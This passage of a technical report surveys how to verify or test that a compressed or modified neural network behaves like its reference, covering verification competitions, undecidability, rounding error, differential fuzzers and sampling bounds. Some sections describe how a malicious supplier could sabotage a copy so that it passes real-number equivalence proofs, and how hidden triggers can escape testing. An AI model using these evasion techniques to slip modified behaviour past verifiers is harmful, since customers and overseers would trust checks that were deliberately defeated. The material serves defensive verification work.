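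Comparing two circuits is also coNP-complete, but chip designers do it every day. The theorem is about the worst case, and a synthesis program usually leaves many internal signals unchanged for the checker to match. Comparing neural networks can be easy for a similar reason. ReluDiff quickly proved an aircraft network equivalent to a copy whose weights differed only by rounding, with an average difference of 0.00009. It was much slower on retrained copies, where the average difference was 0.48, and timed out for small values of epsilon.

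VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, uses translated 3SAT formulas as one test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that four tools settled all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables. A SAT solver would easily solve formulas of that size. Another test uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with fewer ReLU units that stay on or stay off throughout the input region. The two best tools still settled all 120 queries, but a tool called n2v settled only 33. A supplier could rewrite a copy in the same way to obstruct a proof without changing the copy's behavior.

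### How large a network the tools can handle

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest with eight teams and 25 sets of queries. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both times, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Its results on some of the sets show where the difficulty lies:

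| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

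VGG16 is the largest network for which the competition gives a size. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, is nearly 5,000 times as large. R1 is a transformer, and it has almost nine million times as many parameters as the larger of the competition's two vision transformers. Those two have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component, layer normalization, with a different one. They classify about 60% of test images correctly.

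The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In some of the VGG16 queries, only one pixel can change, so most of the network's units stay on or stay off for every allowed input. No tool proved any query about the much smaller traffic-sign networks.

One reply is to train networks so that they are easier to verify. The 2026 competition included six image classifiers of this kind. When their designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about them, about 5% were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, and those queries alone took almost 35 days of computing. These networks are also less accurate. Those built to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel classify only about 57% of small photographs correctly. Retraining also doesn't help a customer whose reference already exists, because the retrained reference would itself be a modified copy.

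Nearly all the competition's queries concern one network at a time. Until recently the standard language for writing queries, VNN-LIB, allowed nothing else, so anyone comparing two networks had to merge them into one file. The tool then verified a file that nobody would deploy, and it couldn't reuse what it had learned about one network when analyzing the other. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, present a version that allows several networks in one query. With x and x′ as the inputs and y and y′ as the outputs, a query for epsilon-equivalence can now ask for values such that

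x = x′ and (y − y′ ≥ ε or y′ − y ≥ ε)

If no such values exist, the networks are epsilon-equivalent. The query can also declare one network "isomorphic to" another, meaning they have the same structure but may have different weights. Roy and colleagues intend this declaration for retrained and quantized copies.

The language requires both sides of a comparison to have the same number type, though, so a query can't directly subtract a quantized copy's 16-bit output from the original's 32-bit output. The query's author would have to declare both networks as working with real numbers, and the standard treats answers to such queries as possibly unsound.

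The 2026 competition included 50 queries named "isomorphic ACAS Xu", after the aircraft networks. α,β-CROWN proved 46 and found counterexamples for the other four. The name suggests that the queries compare networks of the same structure, but the organizers had no description of the set when they published the results.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) checks compressed copies of a network by letting each weight vary within an interval, so that one proof covers every copy whose weights fall inside the intervals. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers, it proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their correct label when the weights of one layer could shift by 0.2% of their range, about as much as rounding to 8 bits shifts them. An earlier method proved this for 13. But quantization normally rounds every layer, and NNV3 becomes much slower as more layers vary. It also doesn't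 model the integer arithmetic that many quantized networks run on. NNV3 also handles video and graph networks, and for networks too large for a proof, it offers a statistical guarantee from sampled inputs instead.

### Texts of any length

The networks in these competitions take a fixed number of inputs, but a language model takes text of varying length. If that length has no limit, equivalence can be *undecidable*, meaning no program can give the right answer for every pair of models, however long it runs.

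The classic result concerns recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a fixed list of numbers called the state. In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a recurrent network with fractional weights can simulate any computer program, provided that its arithmetic is exact and its numbers can have unlimited digits. The network stores the program's memory in the digits of a single number. To add a bit b to the memory, it replaces the number q with

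q/4 + (2b + 1)/4

Starting from 0, storing the bit 1 gives 0.75, and then storing the bit 0 gives 0.4375. The network can recover the bits in reverse order, but each bit it stores requires two more binary digits.

So no program can decide whether any two such networks are equivalent. Suppose the reference always outputs 0, while the modified copy simulates one step of some program for each token it reads and outputs 1 if the program has stopped. The two networks agree on all texts exactly when the program never stops, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program stops. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2018) proves that equivalence is undecidable even for simple language models with one recurrent ReLU layer, again assuming exact arithmetic.

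Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which removes the theoretical obstacle for recurrent networks. A network with 100 state values of 16 bits each has at most 2^1600 states, so two such networks have at most 2^3200 joint states. If the two ever disagree, they disagree on some text no longer than the number of joint states. A program could compare them on every text up to that length, but 2^3200 has 964 digits, so the check is infeasible.

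Transformers have no fixed-size state, because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, by Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, studies transformer encoders that read a whole text and then accept or reject it. The paper shows that no algorithm can always determine whether such an encoder accepts any text at all, under the idealized assumptions common in theoretical work, which don't limit numbers to a fixed width. With fixed-width arithmetic the problem becomes decidable, but some versions still take exponential time or worse. Checking whether two encoders are equivalent is at least as hard, because you can find out whether an encoder accepts any text by comparing it with one that always rejects.

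Deployed language models use fixed-width numbers and have a maximum text length, so none of these undecidability theorems applies to them directly. In principle, one could compare two models on every possible text. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens, which is too many to test.

### Proofs about exact numbers

Deployed networks round the results of their calculations, so a property proved for real-number arithmetic can be false for the program the customer runs. Jia and Rinard demonstrated this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They found small changes to images that altered the label, even though a complete verifier had certified that the label would stay the same under such changes.

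One might expect verifiers with looser bounds to be safer, because the slack could absorb the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a verifier whose own correctness has a machine-checked proof and which calculates with exact fractions. It certifies that an input keeps its label within a distance r if

m > L · r

where m is the winning answer's lead over a rival and L limits how fast that lead can change as the input changes. The check takes milliseconds, and other researchers have applied it to models with billions of parameters, though it concerns one network's robustness and not the difference between two.

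For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search at 0.3, the usual distance for digits, found none. The rounding errors in these networks happened to be tiny.

Murray then deliberately changed the digit classifier's weights, adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. With exact arithmetic, this makes almost no difference. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, neighboring numbers around a million are 0.0625 apart, so 0.35 and 0.40 both become 1,000,000.375. The subtraction removes the million but leaves the rounding error. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same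 change produced 204 false certificates on images of clothing and 370 on small photographs. The true counts could be higher, because the search could have missed some.

A malicious supplier could use the same idea against an equivalence proof. It could insert one layer that adds a million to every value and another that subtracts it. Over the real numbers, the copy would equal the reference, so a perfect verifier would certify it. When deployed, the copy would round every value passing through those layers to the nearest sixteenth. *No Soundness in the Real World* presents networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

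The remedy is to bound the rounding separately. Murray's new verifier calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the certified distance, and requires the winner's lead to cover that as well. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It also kept most of the valid ones, except on the small photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered much of the loss. For equivalence, the corresponding calculation is simple. If a proof over real numbers limits the difference to ε, and rounding moves the two networks' outputs by at most ρ and ρ′, then the deployed networks differ by less than

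ε + ρ + ρ′

For the sabotaged copy, ρ′ would be large, and the customer would see that the guarantee is weak. But the bounds hold only for the arithmetic the analysis assumes, so a customer who switches to 16-bit numbers needs to recalculate them.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that violated a query's conditions by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. Since 2026 the organizers have run each proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software, and only those that meet all conditions exactly can overturn another tool's proof.

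### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs with bugs, and equivalence checking can be especially difficult for them. When the copy's weights are only slightly rounded, a unit in the reference and its partner in the copy switch on at almost the same inputs, so a verifier that splits the input region at both switching points creates an extremely thin slice between them. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues found that their linear solver could give wrong results on such slices. In one case, it returned very different maximums for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. They added a second solver that uses exact fractions to confirm that a slice is empty before the program discards it.

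Tools in the 2026 competition gave between 0 and 955 incorrect answers each. Agate had the most, mostly because a late bug garbled its counterexamples. Running the network on a claimed counterexample exposes this kind of mistake, but not false proofs. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept any proof that no valid counterexample contradicts. One tool, SobolBox, reports proofs after sampling inputs and searching for extreme outputs, a method its developer describes as unsound. It still got full marks on two sets of queries. On a third, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool, although two of its other answers there were wrong.

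On a set of 200 vision transformer queries, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all of them, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's proofs are false. But the set's designers had removed every query for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well. They warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

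A better test includes counterexamples that its designers know about but standard searches are unlikely to find. The competition's SoundnessBench includes such counterexamples in some of its 60 queries. α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples and gave one incorrect answer, while NeuralSAT found 13 and gave eight incorrect answers. Vibecheck's developers had Claude Code write it in two months, but it found 39, gave no incorrect answers in the entire main track, and finished second overall.

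As with circuits, a separate and much simpler program can check a verifier's reasoning if the verifier writes it down as a *proof certificate*. In work from 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues adapted a standard method from linear optimization for this. Suppose that in one branch of the proof a ReLU unit is on, so its output y equals its input x. The region guarantees x ≤ 1, and a counterexample would need y ≥ 2. The certificate instructs the checker to add up three inequalities:

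y − x ≤ 0

x ≤ 1

−y ≤ −2

The left sides cancel and the right sides add up to −1, which gives 0 ≤ −1. This is impossible, so no counterexample exists in this branch. The checker repeats this for every branch and confirms that the branches together cover the whole region.

A proof may have millions of branches, so its certificate can be enormous, and the complexity results suggest that no format can keep every certificate short. A certificate that assumes exact real arithmetic doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, though its organizers call requiring them a long-term goal.

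### Small regions and unnatural inputs

Even a correct proof covers only the inputs in its region. The region can be meaningful for the aircraft networks, because their five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, and an engineer can state the ranges that matter. Another set in the competition has two to six inputs and covers every state a control system could be in.

An image has thousands of input values, and the regions are tiny. The vision transformer queries let each pixel change by one brightness level out of 255. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel usually changes many pixels by far more. One set of queries uses physical camera movements, but some of these are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. A certificate for 1,000 such regions covers only 1,000 test images and their near-duplicates, so a user's next photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them.

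A more promising approach uses a second network, which generates images, to describe natural variation. In one set of 72 queries, the generator distorts a handwritten digit to imitate slanted handwriting, and the verifier checks every distortion within a given range. Six tools settled all 72. The proof covers changes that people would recognize, but only as the generator produces them, and somebody has to judge whether its images are realistic.

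Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of inputs for text. One option is to let each word change to one of several synonyms. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, but they all have the same structure, and some will mean something different from the original.

The competition's text queries, called safeNLP, use sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains all of these lists and checks whether a small classifier gives every point in it the same label. Two tools settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs leave out the language model, which is by far the larger part of the system. A new rewording may also land outside the box, and a counterexample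 inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

With equivalence checking, the customer doesn't have to specify the right label for every input in the region. But if the reference mislabels one of those inputs, a proof of Top-1 equivalence guarantees that the copy gives the same wrong label.

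## How to search for inputs on which two models disagree

Proofs work only for fairly small networks and narrow sets of inputs, but anyone who can run two models can search for an input on which they disagree. Ordinary test data contains few such inputs. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared an image classifier with an 8-bit copy, and the two gave different labels for only 62 of 10,000 test images. The paper's search program then altered 500 test images step by step and found a disagreement starting from every one, after an average of about 30 attempts per image.

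Attacking only one of the models is a poor way to find disagreements. A small change to an image can cause a classifier to mislabel it, but the same change usually causes the other model to mislabel it too. Tian and colleagues made such images for three compressed digit classifiers. On average, only 18.6 out of 10,000 made the compressed model and its original disagree.

### The search loop

Programs that search this way are fuzzers, like those that compiler testers use. To check a modified copy g against a reference f, with a declared region D, a fuzzer can proceed as follows:

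1. Fill a pool with *seeds*, which are ordinary inputs on which f and g agree.
2. Pick an input from the pool and apply a *mutation*, a small change such as adding noise to an image or replacing a word.
3. Discard the result if it lies outside X, the set of inputs under comparison.
4. Run f and g on it.
5. If the outputs differ by more than the equivalence relation allows, check that the input lies outside D and that the difference is above the noise floor. If so, save the input as a counterexample.
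6. Otherwise, compute a feedback score, and add the input to the pool if the score is high enough.
7. Return to step 2 until the time runs out.

The test in step 5 is the *oracle*. Most of the fuzzers described below accept any change of label, because their developers had no declared changes to exclude. When there is a declaration, the oracle has to check whether the mutated input, rather than the seed, is inside D, because replacing one word can turn a question about hotels into a question about politics. If the mutated input is inside D, the fuzzer can still check whether the copy's output meets the specification S.

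Noise is a bigger problem here than in a random sample. A search tends to collect inputs on which two answers are almost tied, and rounding alone can decide those. The tester should therefore run both models several times on each candidate, with different batch sizes and machines. Suppose that both models choose between two tied answers at random. With five runs each, the probability that the reference always gives one answer and the copy always gives the other is

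2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

Among 10,000 such ties, about 20 would still look like real disagreements. With ten runs each, the expected number falls to 0.02.

### Why code coverage does not carry over

The feedback score in step 6 determines where the search goes next. Ordinary fuzzers keep an input if it reaches new code, and NEZHA keeps it if two programs take a new pair of branches. Both rules depend on branches being discrete, so that a program either takes a branch or doesn't.

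A neural network's code has few decisions of this kind because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the branches depend mainly on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on the numbers in them. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks and found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of each network's Python code.

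Running part of a network reveals less than running a line of code, because a changed weight helps compute nearly every output and shifts most of them only slightly, while a faulty line has no effect until the program reaches it. The tester therefore needs to find inputs on which many small shifts add up to a different answer.

The closest thing to a program branch in a neural network is a ReLU unit switching on or off, but 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns. A fuzzer that counted every new pattern as new coverage would keep almost every input it tried. If it only recorded whether each unit had ever been on, it would soon stop finding new coverage.

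### Counting active units

Pei and colleagues recorded each unit separately. They defined *neuron coverage* as the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input. For a set of tests T and a set of units N,

coverage(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here is a made-up layer with four units and three test inputs:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
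|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

With t = 0, the first input activates units 1 and 3, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The second adds unit 2 and raises coverage to 75%. The third activates no new units, so a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would discard it, even though it is the first input to activate units 2 and 3 together. With t = 0.5, the same three inputs cover 50% of the layer.

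Neuron coverage ignores which units are active together, and this is a serious weakness. In *DeepXplore*, Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car because its units for "nose" and "red" are rarely active together. A picture of an ordinary face would activate the "nose" unit and a picture of a red car would activate the "red" unit, so neuron coverage would count both as tested even though no test had shown the network a red nose.

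DeepXplore, the program, compares networks that people trained separately for the same task. It starts from an image that all of them label c and alters it until one network changes its answer. For two networks, it tries to increase

f_c(x) − λ₁·g_c(x) + λ₂·n(x)

where f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the networks give to label c, and n is the output of a unit that no test has activated yet. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each term. The program calculates how each pixel affects the total and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it. Suppose λ₁ = 1 and both networks start out 90% sure that an image shows a car. Leaving aside the last term, the total is 0. If a change lowers f's probability to 0.8 and g's to 0.4, the total rises to 0.4, and the program continues from there.

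DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks, using 2,000 seeds per network. In one case, a self-driving network correctly steered left on the original picture but steered right, into a guardrail, after DeepXplore made the picture slightly darker.

A modified copy is usually much more similar to its reference than these networks were to each other, so Pei and colleagues also compared a digit classifier with very similar ones. When the two training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, the program needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616, and when they differed by a single image, it stopped after 1,000 steps without finding one.

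Later researchers proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them:

- *k-multisection coverage* divides the range of outputs that each unit produced on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. With k = 10, a unit needs at least ten different inputs.
- *Boundary coverage* counts outputs above or below that range, and *strong activation coverage* only those above it.
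- *Top-k coverage* counts the units that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one input.

In the example, top-1 coverage is 50%, because unit 1 is the most active on the first two inputs and unit 2 on the third. A search using this measure would have kept x₃. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes *sign-sign coverage*, which applies to pairs of units in neighboring layers. A pair is covered if both units change sign between two inputs while every other unit in the first unit's layer keeps its sign. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports a test set's score on all the measures in the list above, along with neuron coverage and a stricter measure borrowed from ordinary software testing.

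### Distance from earlier activations

TensorFuzz, a fuzzer by Odena and Goodfellow, compares whole lists of activations instead of single units. It stores the activations of every input in its pool, and keeps a new input if the distance from its activations to the closest stored list is greater than a limit L. Storing only the logits or the layer just before them is often enough.

In the four-unit example, the third input is at a distance of 0.91 from the first and

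√(0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.51

from the second. TensorFuzz would therefore keep it if L were 0.5 and discard it if L were 0.6. Choosing L takes some trial and error. If L is too small, almost everything counts as new, and if it is too large, the pool stops growing.

Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and made a copy with weights and activations reduced to 16 bits. The two models agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then mutated test images, letting each pixel value change by up to 0.4, and found disagreements for 70% of the images it started from. A random search with the same number of mutations found none.

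In this experiment, TensorFuzz measured novelty using only the 32-bit model's activations. It could therefore detect new behavior in the reference, but it could not detect the copy diverging from the reference until their labels differed.

### Scores based on near-ties and differences

Compression moves a classifier's decision boundaries only slightly, so most disagreements lie close to a boundary, where the two highest logits are nearly equal. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) therefore searches near these boundaries. It keeps a population of 1,000 altered versions of a seed image, prioritizes those with the smallest gap between the two highest logits, and combines them by exchanging pixels. It needs the logits of at least one model but no gradients or internal activations.

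Xie and colleagues compared their program with the two earlier ones on copies in which they had reduced some or all of the weights from 32 to 16 bits. Each program had two minutes for each of 100 seeds. The table shows the share of seeds from which each program found a disagreement.

| Network | Share of weights cut | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
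| LeNet-1 (digits) | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 100% | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |

DiffChaser clearly performed best, but TensorFuzz's scores of 0 to 2% on digits are hard to reconcile with the 70% that its developers reported. The two experiments used different networks and time limits, and Xie and colleagues had to adapt TensorFuzz to another software library. Rankings of fuzzers may depend heavily on such differences.

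DiffChaser also found disagreements between the original networks and copies that had been converted to another platform without compression. When Xie and colleagues converted the three networks to the format of TensorFlow Lite, which runs models on phones, the program found a disagreement for 4 to 18% of the seeds. For Apple's CoreML, it found one for 85 to 100%. They suspect that the platforms round numbers or implement operations differently. A tester who includes the change of platform in the noise floor would dismiss many of these disagreements, but a conversion bug could be causing some of them.

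DFLARE, the program that Tian and colleagues built, scores the difference between the two models directly. While both still give the same label, the score is

|p_f(x) − p_g(x)| / 0.001 + novelty

where p_f and p_g are the two models' probabilities for that label. The novelty term is 1 if the program hasn't yet seen a similar *pair* of outputs, and 0 if it has. Suppose the best input so far has a difference of 0.020 and its outputs are no longer new, so its score is 20. A mutated version with a difference of 0.0195 and new outputs scores 20.5 and replaces it. One with a difference of 0.0185 scores at most 19.5, so the program discards it. Novelty thus matters only when two inputs are nearly equal in other respects.

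DFLARE keeps only one input and runs each model once per step, whereas DiffChaser evaluates a whole population of inputs. Tian and colleagues tested both on 21 pairs of models, with up to three minutes per seed. DFLARE found a disagreement from every seed and needed 25 attempts on average, compared with 3,642 for DiffChaser. On three large photograph classifiers, DiffChaser succeeded for only 12 to 21% of the seeds.

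The number of attempts needed to find a disagreement shows how close ordinary images are to one, though not how often users will run into one. Tian and colleagues made 13 copies of a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, pruning a different layer in each. Every copy's accuracy was within 0.1 points of the original's 86.34%, so accuracy offered almost no basis for choosing among them. But DFLARE needed far more attempts when the last layer was pruned than when the first was. In a separate test, they changed between 10 and 50% of a network's weights by a tenth of their value, and disagreements became easier to find as the share of changed weights grew.

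DRFuzz, a fuzzer from 2023, looks for regressions between successive versions of a model, which are inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. This suits a developer who wants each version to be better than the last. Like the compatibility measure that You and colleagues used, DRFuzz does not count cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

The best score depends on the equivalence relation. Searching for near-ties works well for Top-1 equivalence but badly for delta-Top-1 equivalence, which excludes inputs where the reference's confidence is below delta. For delta-Top-1 equivalence, the fuzzer should keep the reference's confidence above delta while raising the copy's probability for a different answer. This search will find fewer disagreements, but rounding is much less likely to explain them.

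### Does coverage help?

Neuron coverage is a flawed measure of how thorough a set of tests is, because the threshold and other settings affect whether the tests appear sufficient. Odena and Goodfellow cite work by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random images gave a digit classifier nearly 100% coverage. When Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs of each layer and used a threshold of 0.75, all 10,000 test images together covered only 58 to 84% of the units in three digit classifiers.

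Pei and colleagues also ran DeepXplore with and without the coverage term, using 2,000 digit images as seeds each time:

| Run | Disagreements without coverage term | Disagreements with it | Average distance from seed without it | Average distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

Pei and colleagues measure variety by distance, the sum of all pixel changes. They argue that a high count of disagreements means little, since anyone can turn one disagreement into hundreds by altering a few pixels. That is reasonable, but a larger pixel change doesn't guarantee that a disagreement has a different cause either. Neuron coverage rose by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, so the experiment gives little idea of what a large increase would achieve.

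*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found little evidence that networks that developers test and retrain to high coverage are more robust. This is a reason to doubt that coverage measures the quality of testing. But robustness is a property of a single network, and coverage could be useless for predicting it and still help find differences between two networks.

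Defenders of coverage have responded with better measures. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) adds a separate measure for each layer because different layers respond to features of different granularity. Kim and colleagues proposed *surprise adequacy*, which estimates how likely an input would be under the distribution of the training data, so that testers can look for surprising inputs. This makes more sense than counting active units, but it still concerns a single model. An input can score as equally surprising on the reference and the copy and still produce the same answer from both.

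Coverage has done better as a guide for the search. TensorFuzz succeeded on the 16-bit copy where a random search with the same number of mutations failed. In a test with a deliberately unsafe calculation, TensorFuzz reached an invalid number in all ten runs, while random search, again with the same number of mutations, never did. The DFLARE experiment is closer to the problem of checking a copy. When Tian and colleagues removed the novelty term and kept only the difference in probabilities, the average success rate fell from 100% to 83%, and the program needed 55 times as many attempts on average.

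Novelty helped most on two of the 8-bit digit classifiers, where success without it fell to about 40%. A likely reason is that both models are almost certain about most digits, so the difference in their probabilities stays near zero whatever the mutation. The score then can't guide the search, which gets stuck unless something else rewards trying different inputs.

DFLARE's novelty term resembles NEZHA's rule for pairs of error codes, because both reward new combinations of the two systems' outputs. Tian and colleagues compared the term only with using no novelty term, so their result shows that rewarding novelty helps, but not whether rewarding new pairs works better than rewarding new outputs from one model alone.

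A tester with access to both networks' activations could also record four states for each pair of matching units: both on, both off, only the reference's on, and only the copy's on. Suppose one test turns a pair of units on in both networks and another turns it off in both. Each network's own coverage is then complete for that unit. An input that turns the unit on only in the reference would not increase either network's coverage, but it would add a new state to the joint record and show where the two networks have begun to behave differently. The record is small, with only 4,000 states for 1,000 pairs. Like neuron coverage, it ignores combinations of units within a layer.

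Limited access to a model's internals often makes this search difficult. Tian and colleagues explain that software for running compressed models on phones usually returns only the final output, and that gradients don't exist for whole-number weights. They therefore designed DFLARE to need only the two models' output probabilities.

### Keeping the inputs realistic

Mutation can produce inputs that no user would send. In *Differencing Neural Networks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer note that random noise may make two versions of a network disagree, but such inputs are unlikely in practice. If the agreed set X contains every possible image, such a disagreement is a valid counterexample, but a supplier can fairly reply that it doesn't matter.

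DeepXplore changes inputs only in ways that could really happen. For photographs, it changes the brightness of the whole picture, covers one rectangle as if something were blocking the lens, or adds small black patches that look like dirt. For Android apps, it only adds entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions, because removing a permission could stop the app from working. Pei and colleagues wrote these rules by hand for each type of data.

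A limit on the total change is easier to apply but less reliable. TensorFuzz's limit of 0.4 per pixel is large if pixel values run from 0 to 1, although Odena and Goodfellow judged that nearly all digits remained recognizable. DFLARE only keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. Its mutations include blurring and types of noise that real cameras produce, but applying them repeatedly can still make a picture unrecognizable.

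Shriver and colleagues propose training a *generative adversarial network* to produce images that resemble a given collection, then searching among the images it can generate. DRFuzz also uses such a network to keep its mutated images realistic. The network limits how varied the results can be. If it never produces foggy images, the search will not find a disagreement that occurs only in fog.

Comparing two models doesn't require knowing the right label, so a mutated 4 doesn't have to remain a 4. The tester can use stronger mutations as long as the result is something a user might send.

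Mutation also makes it harder to tell which inputs belong to D. If a classifier decides this, its developers probably tested it only on ordinary inputs, so it may fail to recognize a political question with two misspelled words. A person should therefore check a sample of the disagreements the oracle rejected as well as those it accepted.

### Searching through text

DeepXplore can make a pixel slightly darker, but a fuzzer for text can't change a token slightly, because there is no token halfway between "hotel" and "protest". It has to change whole tokens, and the number of possible changes is enormous. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about two million ways to replace one token and 1.9 trillion ways to replace two.

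*TensorFuzz* mutates text by deleting, inserting or replacing a random character. Odena and Goodfellow tested it on a small model trained to continue Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. They measured coverage by the model's internal state after it had read the prompt, and searched for prompts that made it produce any of ten forbidden words. After 24 hours, TensorFuzz had found prompts for six of the words and random search had found prompts for one. Both methods also found prompts that made the model repeat a word too often. They ran each method once on one tiny model, so the results are only weak evidence that coverage would help with today's language models.

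Random character changes mostly produce misspellings. Replacing words with synonyms, or having another language model reword the prompt, produces more natural text but keeps the search closer to what the tester already had in mind. The choice depends on the customer's users. A public chatbot receives many misspelled prompts, but a program that sends automatically generated requests may never produce one.

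Language models also offer a more detailed score than a change of label. Almeida Felicio proved that the winning token can change only if the total variation is at least half the reference's margin. A fuzzer could therefore compute

r = 2 × total variation / margin

for each position in a text and try to raise the largest value. If the margin is 0.5 and the total variation is 0.05, r is 0.2 and the winner cannot have changed. With a margin of 0.08 and the same total variation, r is 1.25 and a change is possible. This score rewards both the near-ties that DiffChaser looks for and the differences that DFLARE measures. It also becomes very large at exact ties, so a tester should exclude positions where the margin is below some minimum, such as 0.1.

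Differences that look like harmless rounding on ordinary texts can be serious on inputs found by search. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes inputs for which numerical precision alone determined whether a language model's response was safe or unsafe.

Once a fuzzer has found a disagreement, it can simplify the input by undoing one mutation or deleting one word at a time, much as McKeeman's system shortened C programs. For text, it has to repeat all the oracle's checks after each step, since deleting a word can move the prompt into the declared region or turn a clear difference into a near-tie. The shorter prompt is easier for a person to judge, and if several long prompts shrink to the same phrase, their disagreements probably have the same cause.

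## What a passed test shows, and why hidden triggers escape it

If a fuzzer runs for a week without finding a disagreement, the tester learns only that this search failed. Random sampling finds fewer disagreements, but a sample with none puts an upper limit on how often the two models disagree.

### The limit from a clean sample

Suppose the reference and the copy disagree on a fraction p of a customer's requests. The customer draws n requests independently at random, runs both models on each, and sees no disagreement. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

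(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The second line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, accurate for small p. With 10,000 clean comparisons, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 3,000 disagreements in ten million requests. To lower the limit to ten in ten million, the customer needs three million clean comparisons. If the sample contains a single disagreement, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

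The limit is much looser for any one type of request. If 2% of requests concern medication, a sample of 10,000 contains about 200 of them, and the limit for those is 3/200, or 1.5%. The requests must also be drawn independently. Ten messages from one conversation resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than ten separate requests. Each new version also needs a fresh sample, because if a supplier sees which requests failed and repairs those, the corrected copy will pass the old sample even if it has other faults.

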